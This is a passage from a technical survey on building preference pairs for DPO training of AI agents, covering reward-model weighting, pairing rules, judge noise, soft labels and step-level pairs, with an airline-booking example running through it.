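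They also tested whether weighting the criteria improves the ranking. The benchmark's official importance weights improved it in four of ten settings, worsened it in four and left it unchanged in two. Weights learned from labelled examples improved it in nine. However, the correct ranking in this test was based on the number of criteria satisfied, which favours equal weights over the official ones. The test is also a poor guide for the airline, where one broken rule should outweigh several minor successes. Clipping limits the influence of every criterion, including the one on confirmation, so the airline would have to apply its veto afterwards.

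*From Structure to Validity* (2026) casts doubt on how much any of these refinements matter. It kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and compared importance weights from 1 to 5, weights adjusted by a separate scheme, and totals built through a hierarchy. No method was consistently better. With one judge, the plain weighted sum was the most accurate, and with another, the adjusted weights gained only 0.27 percentage points. The study measured evaluation accuracy, not the effect on a trained policy, where Fan and colleagues found a larger difference. Its results are still a reason to improve the criteria before refining the formula.

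### Learned weights in the Similar reward model

Weights can also vary from task to task. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (Miao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward model called Similar. It grades the steps an agent takes on a website, phone or computer, and learns how to combine its five grading dimensions. Similar came out in March 2025, before the other methods in this section, and is closer to the airline problem because it is used to train agents.

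To label a step, the method simulates several continuations from it and checks which of them finish the task. Three dimensions come from these simulations:

- **Helpfulness** is the step's contribution to completing the task, positive or negative.
- **Odds of success** is the share of continuations that succeed.
- **Efficiency** is the reduction in the average number of steps remaining, divided by the number needed at the start.

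GPT-4o gives yes/no judgements on the other two dimensions, task relevance (whether the step relates to the instruction) and coherence (whether it follows sensibly from the previous step). In the paper's example of a three-step task, two of the three continuations from the second step succeed, so the step's odds of success are 2/3. The step cuts the number of remaining steps from two to one, so its efficiency is 1/3.

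The paper prints this formula for helpfulness:

$$H_i = \frac{1 - AC_{i-1}}{M - i + 1}\,(1 - 2r_i), \qquad AC_i = \max(AC_{i-1} + H_i,\ 0)$$

$M$ is the total number of steps, $AC$ is the progress accumulated so far, starting at zero, and $r_i$ is 1 if at least one continuation from step $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. The sign of $1 - 2r_i$ appears to be reversed. In the three-step example, every correct step should have a helpfulness of 1/3, but for the first step the formula gives (1/3) × (1 − 2) = −1/3. Replacing $1 - 2r_i$ with $2r_i - 1$ gives 1/3 for the first step, (2/3)/2 = 1/3 for the second and (1/3)/1 = 1/3 for the third. In their instructions to judges, Miao and colleagues also describe a wrong step with four steps to go as −1/4, which fits the corrected sign. The error is probably only in the text, because people agreed with 87.9% of a sample of the helpfulness preferences.

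A tree search uses the sum of the five scores to decide which branches to explore. With GPT-4o as the agent, Miao and colleagues collected 10,000 attempts on four benchmarks and built 110,000 preference pairs from the step scores. They used 78,000 for training and 32,000 for testing.

The researchers first trained a vision-language model to predict the five scores by minimising squared error. They then froze this model and trained a small gating network that reads the task and outputs five non-negative weights that add up to one. They trained the network with the Bradley-Terry loss, so that the chosen action in each pair would get the higher weighted total. Because the pairs came from the automatic scores, the network mostly learned trade-offs already built into the labels rather than independent human priorities.

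On the test set, where a model must pick the better of two actions, Similar averaged 60.8% and GPT-4o 39.5%. Guessing should give 50%, since the instructions did not allow ties, and the paper does not explain why GPT-4o scored lower. Counting unusable answers as wrong might account for some of the gap, especially for Qwen2-VL, which scored 10.3%. But the version of Similar built on Qwen2-VL should always produce a choice, because it calculates a number for each action, and it still scored only 46.5%. Widespread labeling errors also seem unlikely, since people accepted 78.8% to 93.5% of the sampled preferences on each dimension. The scores may still show which model did better, but they are not reliable measures of accuracy on a two-way choice.

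The training results are more informative. Miao and colleagues used different reward models to label the same kind of agent data, turned the labels into preference pairs, and trained two open agents, OS-Atlas and UGround, on those pairs with DPO. The table shows the share of held-out tasks each agent completed.

| Source of preferences | OS-Atlas, WebArena | OS-Atlas, Android World | UGround, WebArena | UGround, Android World |
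|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 20.2% | 30.4% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Untrained Llama 3.2 Vision judge | 22.4% | 31.3% | 23.4% | 33.0% |
| Same model trained by reinforcement learning | 27.0% | 33.6% | 29.6% | 33.8% |
| Similar, with regression and learned weights | 37.3% | 34.9% | 36.7% | 34.6% |

On WebArena, a set of website tasks, preferences from Similar helped far more than those from the untrained judge. The gains on Android phone tasks were small. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. It also did not compare the learned weights with equal weights, so the results do not show how much the gating network contributed.

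Miao and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time when Similar was guiding an agent's search for actions during a task, but not when it was labelling pairs for training. With all five dimensions, the agent completed 38.2% of WebArena tasks, compared with 20.6% without Similar. Success fell to 33.9% without helpfulness, 35.7% without odds of success, 36.5% without efficiency, 37.2% without task relevance and 37.7% without coherence. With only the three dimensions from the simulations, the agent completed 35.9% of tasks, so GPT-4o's two judgements added only 2.3 percentage points. Correlations between dimensions reached almost 0.47, which suggests that some dimensions partly measure the same thing.

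None of the five dimensions measures rule compliance, so Similar would probably give B's unconfirmed charge a high score. Learned weights cannot correct this, because they only change how much each of the designer's chosen dimensions counts.

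## Building preference pairs from scored attempts

Once each attempt has a total score, the designer still has to decide which attempts to pair for DPO. Usually the policy makes several attempts at each task and the judge scores them. A selection rule then picks pairs, filters remove the doubtful ones, and DPO trains the policy on the rest.

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure for a family of Japanese language models. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote four responses, and a second model, gpt-oss-120b, scored most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The team kept a pair only if the top score was above 6, the gap was at least 2, and the longer final answer had at most 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter. For safety prompts, scored from 1 to 5, the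 top score had to be above 3 and the gap at least 1. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of the two Japanese models.

The minimum top score keeps the policy from learning to imitate the best of four bad answers. The minimum gap removes pairs whose order may be due to noise. Judges often favour longer answers, so without the length limit DPO would teach the policy to write more. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (2026) instead drops pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) also removes pairs of nearly identical texts, which provide little training signal for DPO.

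A limit on the length of the whole attempt could remove pairs that train an agent to work efficiently, such as attempts A and B, where only A made needless searches. Applying the limit only to the agent's closing message would avoid this.

### Selection rules

The weighted totals for the four bookings were 4.6 for A, 4.1 for B, 3.8 for C and 2.6 for D. Different rules produce quite different training data from them:

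| Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over D |
| All pairs with unequal scores | A over B, C and D; B over C and D; C over D |
| All pairs at least 1 point apart | A, B and C over D |
| At least 1 point apart, and no worse on any dimension | A and C over D |
| A reference attempt against every attempt below 4.2 | Reference over B, C and D |

Pairing only the best attempt with the worst gives one pair per task and ignores B and C. Using all pairs gets more data from the same judge calls. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trained models to read text from images, scored five outputs per image on four criteria and averaged the scores. It paired every output with every other, which gave ten pairs per image and 237,260 candidate pairs in total, then filtered them by score gap. However, an error in one attempt's score affects every pair that includes that attempt. If the judge scored D too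 low, all three pairs that reject D become less trustworthy.

*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) compared ways to choose preference pairs for training an image generator, with four images per prompt. Training on the pair with the largest score gap gave the fastest progress and the best final result. Training on the pair with the smallest gap did worst, and using all six pairs fell in between.

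Requiring the chosen attempt to be no worse on any dimension removes the pair that prefers B to D, because B scored 2 on rule compliance and D scored 4. The unconfirmed charge then never appears in a preferred attempt. The remaining pairs also don't depend on the designer's weights, since no set of positive weights could reverse them. But few pairs qualify. If the dimensions were independent and had no ties, one attempt would win on every dimension in only a quarter of pairs with three dimensions, and in about 6% with five.

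B now appears in no pair, so the policy learns nothing from B's mistake. A veto would bring B back as a rejected attempt. If the veto sets B's total to 1, a minimum margin of 1 gives the pairs A, C and D over B, along with A and C over D. If it sets B's total to 2.5, the pair D over B drops out because D's total is only 0.1 higher. Both vetoes rank the attempts in the same order, but the minimum margin makes them produce different pairs.

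Building pairs also requires a rule for ties. When several responses shared the top or bottom score, Liu and colleagues randomly picked one chosen response and up to two rejected ones. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which built pairs of agent attempts to test reward models, takes the median score from three judges. It sends tied attempts, and those on which the judges differ by two points or more, for further review and discards any that remain unclear. It also requires the chosen attempt, but not the rejected one, to pass critical constraints regardless of its score.

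### How often noise reverses a pair

The right minimum gap depends on how much the judge's scores vary between readings. Suppose that two attempts have true scores $\Delta$ apart, and that each measured score carries independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. The measured gap is then $\Delta$ plus the difference between two noise terms. That difference has variance $s^2 + s^2$, so its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{2}$. The judge reverses the pair if the measured gap falls below zero, which has probability

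$$P(\text{reversed}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. With $s = 0.5$, as in the airline example, a true gap of 0.5 gives $\Phi(-0.71)$, or about 24%. A true gap of 1 gives 8%, and a gap of 2 gives 0.2%.

A designer sees only the measured gap, which tends to overstate the true one. In the airline example, about 65% of the variance in scores came from stable differences between attempts. If those differences are also normally distributed, the best estimate of the true gap is 65% of the measured gap, and the true gap varies around that estimate with a standard deviation of 0.57. A pair with a measured gap of 1 then has about a 13% chance of being in the wrong order, and a pair with a measured gap of 2 about 1%.

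Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts makes the problem worse, because an attempt can get the top score by being good or by being lucky. If four attempts are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest and lowest scores will still be 1.03 points apart on average, and the pair will pass a minimum gap of 1 about half the time. The average gap grows to 1.54 points with ten equally good attempts and 2.75 with 200. A minimum gap that suits groups of four is therefore too small for larger groups.

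Scoring the two selected attempts again helps because the luck that gave them the highest and lowest scores doesn't carry over to new, independent scores. In the example with equally good attempts, only about 8% of the selected pairs would again show a gap of at least 1 in the same direction. *Aligning Agents via Planning* similarly has a judge compare the two attempts directly and keeps only the pairs where the comparison confirms the original order. Neither check removes a bias that affects every judgment.

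### The quality of the chosen attempt

A larger score gap protects better against noise, but it doesn't always make a better training pair. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Four chat models did not improve steadily as the number of responses grew, and some got worse.

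They then chose responses by their position in each prompt's distribution of scores. The best results usually came from preferring a response about two standard deviations above the mean to one about two below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, about three points more than pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Pairs with a small gap did much worse. Preferring a response two standard deviations above the mean to one that was one above gave a win rate of 34.6%.

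The highest-scoring response still worked well as the chosen one, so noise does not fully explain the trouble with extremes. The harm came mainly from using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. Those pairs also had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as possible overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may be so bad that the policy learns little from telling it apart from a good one.

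The paper's practical rule is to use the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. The worst of five is meant to approximate a response two standard deviations below the mean, but for a normal distribution it is only about 1.2 below on average. With 400 samples, this rule reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best and worst of all the samples. But an earlier paper had reported 48.2% with the usual rule and only five samples, so the extra sampling helped very little.

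*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses from the effect of the chosen response's quality. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairs of these responses. On one dataset, with the worst response always rejected, improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best response always chosen, changing the rejected one from "high" to "worst" raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5.

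In a further test, widening the gap with the same chosen responses added 0.8 to 1.4 points, while using better chosen responses at a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7. *AIR* (2025) found the same pattern with scores out of 10, where pairs such as 9 and 7 trained better models than pairs such as 3 and 1.

These findings support the minimum top score in *LLM-jp-4*. They come from chat models, though, and an agent may fail every attempt at a difficult task. A minimum top score then removes that task from the data, so the policy isn't trained on the tasks it does worst. The designer could sample more attempts at such tasks or add a successful attempt from a stronger model.

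### Adding the gap to the loss

Standard DPO discards the size of the gap once a pair passes the filters. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) puts it back by requiring a larger difference between the two outputs when the judge saw a larger gap. In the form given by *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, the loss for one pair is

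$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(y_w) - \beta h_\theta(y_l) - \alpha f(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the judge's scores for the chosen and rejected outputs, $f$ is an increasing function, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the offset. As before, $h_\theta$ measures how much training has changed the log-probability of an output.

Suppose $f$ leaves the gap unchanged and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1. A and D have a gap of 2.0, so their offset is 0.2. For the expression inside $\sigma$ to reach zero, training must make A about 7.4 times as likely relative to D as it was at the start. For C and D, which have a gap of 1.2, the factor is about 3.3. In standard DPO, the expression starts at zero for both pairs.

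*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) expresses this method and SimPO as versions of a single loss with a target margin. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair, so it encourages a clearer separation between the two attempts but does not account for which wins were larger.

An offset makes DPO depend on the size of the gaps between the judge's scores, whereas standard DPO uses only their order. If the judge mistakenly gives a bad attempt a very high score, the offset pushes the policy further towards that attempt than standard DPO would. Offsets are therefore most useful when the designer trusts the size of the gaps as well as the order.

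### Soft labels and label smoothing

A soft label records how likely the chosen output is to be the better one. If this probability is $q$ and $u = \beta h_\theta(y_w) - \beta h_\theta(y_l)$, the loss for the pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -q\log\sigma(u) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-u)$$

The first term rewards the policy for favouring the chosen output, and the second for favouring the other one. Standard DPO is the case $q = 1$. Label smoothing uses one value for every pair, $q = 1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the assumed share of reversed pairs:

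$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u) - (1-\varepsilon)$. Setting it to zero gives the optimum:

$$u^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the optimum is $\log 9$, or 2.20. Once $u$ passes that point, pushing the two outputs further apart increases the loss. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the loss keeps falling as $u$ grows, so there is no finite optimum. Standard DPO therefore keeps pushing the two outputs apart even when the judge ranked them in the wrong order, although the push weakens as $u$ grows.

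Soft labels can treat each pair differently. Using the noise estimates from the airline example, the probability that each pair is in the right order, and the resulting optimum, are:

| Pair | Measured gap | Probability of correct order | Optimal $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 0.3 | 63% | 0.5 |
| A over B | 0.5 | 72% | 0.9 |
| A over C | 0.8 | 82% | 1.5 |
| C over D | 1.2 | 91% | 2.4 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 96% | 3.1 |
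| A over D | 2.0 | 99% | 4.5 |

The designer can now use all six pairs, with a smaller target separation for the uncertain ones. But soft labels account only for noise in the scores. B over D gets a probability of 96% because the weighted sum places B clearly ahead despite the unconfirmed charge, so the designer still needs a veto or a rule about individual dimensions.

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to get $q$ from a judge. The designer can ask for a verdict several times and average the results, ask for a numerical preference, or read the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible verdicts. Each method gives the judge's own confidence, which may need to be calibrated against expert labels before it is used.

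Their method, DPO-PRO, also allows for errors in $q$ itself. For each pair, it replaces $q$ with the least favourable value within a set distance:

$$\hat p = \begin{cases}\max\big(0,\ q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big) & \text{if } u > 0\\[2pt] \min\big(1,\ q + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big) & \text{if } u \le 0\end{cases}$$

The parameter $\rho$ sets the distance. With $\rho = 0.1$, a $q$ of 0.8 falls to 0.67 once the policy favours the chosen output, which roughly halves the optimal $u$, from 1.39 to about 0.72. If $q$ starts between 0.5 and about 0.65, it falls below 0.5 and the optimal $u$ is zero. DPO-PRO would therefore keep the pair B over C at its starting point, much as if a filter had removed the pair.

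The evidence for DPO-PRO is mixed. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on general chat data after flipping some of the preferences. With 30% flipped, the standard DPO model won 36.2% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers, while three versions of DPO-PRO won between 33.3% and 35.2%. With 60% flipped, the DPO-PRO versions did better, winning 28.0% to 29.0% compared with 27.0% for standard DPO. But when most of the preferences are wrong, a method can do better simply by learning less from them.

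DPO-PRO looked more useful on a public-health task, where the model wrote reward functions for deciding which mothers should receive calls from health workers. A judge compared each pair of functions ten times to estimate $q$. Without added noise, the functions from standard DPO scored 5,465 on a human-designed measure, and those from DPO-PRO scored between 5,531 and 5,797. Both methods scored higher after the researchers flipped 30% of the preferences, and the researchers suggest the flips may have prevented overfitting. Since added noise improved both methods, it is hard to attribute DPO-PRO's gain over standard DPO to better handling of judge error.

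### Always preferring a reference

Pairing the policy's outputs with a reference guarantees a good chosen output even when every attempt fails. But if the reference always wins, DPO can learn anything that distinguishes it from the policy's own work. Pan and colleagues show this by deriving the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected outputs vary independently:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

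$\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of an output among the chosen and rejected examples. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, not the source of the reference outputs. If an output is twice as common among the chosen examples as among the rejected ones and $\beta$ is 0.1, its probability is multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before the final rescaling. The formula doesn't depend on why the output was more common. If airline staff wrote the references and always greeted the customer by name, the policy could learn the greeting as readily as the habit of asking for confirmation.

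Pan and colleagues also analyse training in which the chosen outputs stay fixed while the current policy keeps producing new rejected ones. When $\beta$ is small, DPO in this setting is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen outputs. In their experiments, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with one dataset, and 19.0 and 18.7 with another. A designer who always uses a reference as the chosen output therefore has reason to compare DPO with plain fine-tuning on the references, which needs no judge.

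In *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents*, Luo, Cobbley and colleagues (2025) tried pairs with and without references. They trained UI-TARS-2B, a small agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots. For each instruction and screenshot, the agent proposed ten next actions, so each comparison was between actions in the same situation. GPT-4o was given all ten in one prompt, along with the correct action, and scored each of the ten from 0 to 100.

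The first pairing rule preferred the correct action to every proposal that scored below 80. The second paired the agent's own proposals whenever their scores differed, with no minimum gap. The researchers trained one model on each set of pairs and a third on both. They tested the models on OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks, and averaged three runs:

| Training pairs | Success with up to 15 steps | Success with up to 50 steps |
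|---|---|---|
| None | 6.91% | 8.83% |
| Correct action over low-scoring proposals | 9.18% | 9.01% |
| Higher-scoring over lower-scoring proposals | 8.46% | 8.88% |
| Both sets | 9.33% | 8.24% |

Training on both sets added about nine completed tasks at 15 steps but produced no clear gain at 50. Luo and colleagues suggest that errors may build up over longer runs, and report hardware failures during some of the 50-step tests. At 15 steps, the two pairing rules differed by fewer than three tasks, which is too small a difference to show that either is better.

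Most proposals scored close to zero and very few scored above 50. The cut-off of 80 therefore excluded almost nothing, and the first rule amounted to preferring the correct action nearly every time. The second rule mostly paired poor proposals with each other, and pairs of this kind did badly in the chat experiments. The study didn't compare DPO with fine-tuning on the correct actions, so the judge's scores may have contributed little to the gain.

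*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used whole attempts by much stronger models as references for agents that answered financial questions by calling data tools. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on one set of references. They then had a fine-tuned model attempt a separate set of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each attempt with its reference, with the two presented in random order. They kept only the pairs in which Claude preferred the reference.

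Discarding pairs in which the judge scored the model's attempt above the reference prevents DPO from training the model toward a reference that scored worse. However, pairs with scoring errors that favor the reference stay in the data, while those with errors that favor the attempt are removed. The model is also never trained to prefer one of its own attempts, even when that attempt took a shorter or better route.

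The results depended on the size of the model:

| Measure | 8B, fine-tuned | 8B, then DPO | 32B, fine-tuned | 32B, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer quality (1 to 5) | 2.52 | 2.35 | 1.93 | 2.71 |
| Correctness (1 to 5) | 2.75 | 2.46 | 2.05 | 2.96 |
| Attempts with no final answer | 10.2% | 16.3% | 43.9% | 5.8% |

Much of the 32-billion-parameter model's gain probably came from finishing more often. After fine-tuning, nearly half of its attempts had ended without an answer, which training on pairs of references and failed attempts can correct directly. Cao and colleagues attribute the smaller model's decline to weaker tool selection. DPO raised its average number of tool calls from 5.8 to 7.0, and unhelpful results often filled its context window before it could answer. It may have learned from the references to search widely, but not how to choose what to search for.

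*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), which trained research agents, instead removes truncated, repetitive and malformed attempts from both sides of the pairs, so the policy can't lower the loss just by learning to avoid those faults. This makes sense if the policy already finishes its attempts reliably. In the *FinTrace* experiment, the same filter could have removed the examples that helped the larger model most.

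MiroThinker also adds a supervised loss on the chosen attempts. The DPO loss depends only on how likely the chosen attempt is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The extra loss counteracts this by raising the probability of the chosen attempt. It also trains the model to imitate the chosen attempts more closely, including any flaws they have.

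## Building preference pairs at single steps

Attempts A and B differ mainly in one step: A asked the customer before charging the card, and B did not. A pair of whole attempts doesn't tell DPO which step that was. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so its logarithm is a sum, and the term inside the DPO loss becomes

$$u = \beta\sum_t h_\theta(a_t^w) - \beta\sum_t h_\theta(a_t^l)$$

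Here $a_t^w$ and $a_t^l$ are the actions at step $t$ of the chosen and rejected attempts, and $h_\theta$ is the change in an action's log-probability, as before. The slope of the loss with respect to $h_\theta$ is $-\beta\sigma(-u)$ for every chosen action and $+\beta\sigma(-u)$ for every rejected one. Preferring A to B therefore encourages A's needless searches as strongly as its request for confirmation. It also discourages B's sensible steps along with its premature charge, as an outcome reward does.

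Some of these errors cancel. If both attempts begin with the same action in the same situation, that action appears in both sums and drops out. Over many pairs, if a sensible action is equally common in winning and losing attempts, training raises its probability about as often as it lowers it. Whole-attempt pairs can therefore improve a policy's choices at individual steps, but they need a lot of data, especially when attempts are long.

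A step pair instead compares two actions taken in the same situation $x$, meaning the same task and history. DPO depends on this because the constant $Z(x)$ cancels only when both actions share $x$. Otherwise the comparison mixes the quality of the actions with differences between the situations.

### Matching steps in logged attempts

The cheapest source of step pairs is a set of existing logs in which different attempts reached the same situation. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives an algorithm for a web agent whose steps an automated checker marks as pass or fail:

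1. Give each step a key made of the page address, a hash of the page and the goal. A hash is a short code calculated from the page's content, so a change in the content normally changes the code.
2. Group the steps that have the same key.
3. Within each group, pair every passing action with every failing action. The prompt for the pair is the screenshot, page structure and goal from the passing step.

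Suppose the airline's agent books through a website, and a fifth attempt, E, asks the customer to confirm twice. The log might contain these steps, all with the same goal:

| Attempt | Page address | Page hash | Action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | /fares | 7f2 | Select the refundable fare | Pass |
| C | /fares | 7f2 | Select the partly refundable fare | Fail |
| D | /fares | c19 | Go back and search again | Fail |
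| A | /pay | e04 | Ask the customer to confirm | Pass |
| B | /pay | e04 | Charge the card | Fail |
| A | /pay | e04 | Charge the card (customer has agreed) | Pass |
| E | /pay | e04 | Ask the customer to confirm (customer has agreed) | Fail |

The first group produces one useful pair, which prefers the refundable fare to the partly refundable one. D's step produces none because a price change on the page resulted in a different hash, even though the agent faced the same decision.

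The payment page has two passing and two failing steps, so it produces four pairs. The first correctly ranks A's request for confirmation above B's charge. Two have the same action on both sides, so they provide no training signal. The last ranks A's charge above E's repeated request, which is right once the customer has agreed. But the prompt contains only the page and the goal, so the first and last pairs have identical prompts with opposite preferences and cancel out.

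The algorithm needs to record in both the key and the prompt whether the customer has agreed. Changing only the key would remove the two useless pairs but leave the two contradictory pairs with identical prompts.

Matching also requires each group to contain at least one passing and one failing action. If 10% of actions in a situation fail, independently of each other, the chance that $k$ actions include both kinds is $1 - 0.9^k - 0.1^k$, which is 18% for two actions, 34% for four and 81% for 16. Frequently visited pages can dominate the data, because pairing each of ten passing actions on a page with each of ten failing ones produces 100 pairs.

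The same matching problem arises in reinforcement learning. *TSBPO* (2026) describes GiGPO, which groups steps by what the agent currently observes, and HGPO, which refines those groups by shared history. Including history would separate the payment page before the customer agreed from the same page afterward, but it also makes matches rarer. *PTGPO* (2026) notes that sparse matches limit how much credit its method can assign to an action.

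*Reason in Chains, Learn in Trees* (2026) decides whether to merge two states by testing whether the policy would act similarly in both. For each pair of states, the test samples $K$ actions and takes $K$ model evaluations. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, so comparing each pair at 20 steps with four samples could require 28 × 20 × 4 = 2,240 evaluations. The test is also risky when the policy has a bad habit. If the policy always charges the card on the payment page, the test would treat the states before and after the customer agrees as equivalent, although the policy needs to learn the difference.

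Experts can write matching rules instead. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) notes that read-only actions can usually happen in any order, so two attempts that read the same fares in different orders could count as being in the same state. But deciding which sequences are equivalent requires knowing each tool's side effects, which makes the work hard to automate.

Verma says that pairing whole attempts lowers success rates by about 6.5%, citing TGPO, a method that arranges attempts in a tree. In *TGPO* (2025), the method completed 78.6% of tasks on a shopping benchmark, and DPO completed 72.1%. But KTO, which learns from outputs labelled good or bad without pairing them, reached 77.6% when trained on the tree, so the 6.5-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of pairing steps alone.

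### Sampling alternatives at a saved step

A designer can stop at a step and sample several possible next actions from the policy, so that all the candidates share the same history, instead of waiting for two attempts to coincide. NVIDIA's *DPO with NeMo Customizer* describes software that does this. The software scores the candidates for each turn, then pairs either every two candidates with different scores or only the best and the worst. By default, it skips turns with only one candidate, and it can cap the number of pairs per turn so that no turn dominates.

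Sampling four actions at each of ten steps takes 40 policy outputs and 40 scores, but the agent has to carry out only one action per step. Usable pairs are more common than in logs because the designer chooses the number of candidates. The weakness is that the scorer must judge each action before its effects are known.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the scorer information that the agent lacks. The agent learns to write Python functions with a simulated human collaborator. It starts with an incomplete description and has up to ten rounds to ask questions before submitting its code. During training, the scorer, a second model called the critic, also sees the reference solution, so it can identify whether a question concerns a detail that matters.

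The critic learns from pairs of whole attempts, labelled by their final results. It gives each turn a score $A$, and its training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A(o_t^w,a_t^w,c) - \beta\sum_t A(o_t^l,a_t^l,c)\Big)$$

where $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ is the agent's response and $c$ is the hidden reference. Over many pairs, the critic learns to give high scores to the kinds of turns that occur more often in successful attempts. The agent then proposes 16 responses at each turn, and the critic ranks them. DPO prefers a random response from the top half to a random one from the bottom half.

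| Training method | Success on programming tasks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

The six-point gain over whole-attempt DPO depended on the hidden information; without it, step pairs did worse than whole attempts. SWEET-RL also needed enough data to train its critic. With 3,000 training attempts, SWEET-RL reached 27.6%, compared with 30.6% for whole-attempt DPO. In a separate test of choosing actions, a small untrained judge given the reference solution helped less because the length and format of responses skewed its judgments.

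Hidden information could also skew the critic's scores. If its input includes the airline customer's wish for a refundable ticket, it might score a lucky guess above a question about refunds, which would train the agent to guess when it should ask.

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the policy judges its own steps on mathematics problems. At each step, it writes six candidates, compares them in pairs and counts the wins. The candidate with the most wins becomes both the chosen action and the next step of the solution, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected action. If all six have the same number of wins, the method discards the previous step and its pair, then retries that step.

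Six candidates form 15 pairs, so each step needs at least 15 judgements. Going back to an earlier step is easy in a written solution, but an airline's AI agent may be unable to undo its last action.

Three rounds of DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 51.3 to 55.7, and a 72-billion-parameter model's from 55.9 to 60.6. Judging whole solutions instead of single steps gave final scores of 53.1 and 55.8. However, about four-fifths of the larger model's gain came from two small competition sets, where it gave eight more correct answers in total. The method also doesn't test whether the chosen step is more likely than the rejected one to lead to a correct answer.

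### Branching with tree search

Tree search provides that test by continuing from different actions and recording the results. Zhai, Yang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, used it on shopping and question-answering tasks. The search repeatedly follows a promising path, samples several next actions, and lets the agent continue until the task ends or it reaches a step limit. Each state's value $V$ is the average reward of the runs that passed through it. To choose a path, the search picks the state with the highest value of

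$$V(s) + \sqrt{\frac{\eta \ln N(\text{parent})}{N(s)}}$$

where $N$ counts visits and $\eta$ controls exploration. The second term favours states that the search has rarely visited.

An action's Q-value is the reward expected after taking it, which the method estimates as the value of the state the action leads to. To build preference pairs, the method finds the best completed attempt. At each step of that attempt, it pairs the action taken, marked as preferred, with the alternative that has the lowest Q-value.

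Zhai and colleagues used these pairs to train a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model to choose among actions the agent proposes. With five proposals per step, the average shopping reward rose from 0.30 to 0.61, compared with 0.50 for a selector trained on pairs of whole attempts. This is direct evidence that step pairs help train a model that selects actions, but the result doesn't cover training a policy that generates them.

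On new pairs, the selector picked the preferred action 83% of the time in shopping but only 67% in question answering, where rewards were 0 or 1. Training on fewer than 400 pairs, from about 250 tasks, improved question answering significantly.

Most of the compute goes to running many continuations. The search must also be able to return to earlier states, so the airline would need a test copy of its booking system. Using only a few runs per action also produces false preferences. If five equally good actions each succeed half the time, running each once gives at least one success and one failure 94% of the time, so the search would usually produce a preference between equally good actions.

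### Replacing one step of an attempt

Iterative step-level process refinement (IPR), an early method of this kind for language-model agents, starts from an expert's successful attempt. In Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, the agent follows the expert's first $t-1$ steps and then takes over. The method scores both the expert's action and the agent's own by sampling five continuations after each and averaging their final rewards:

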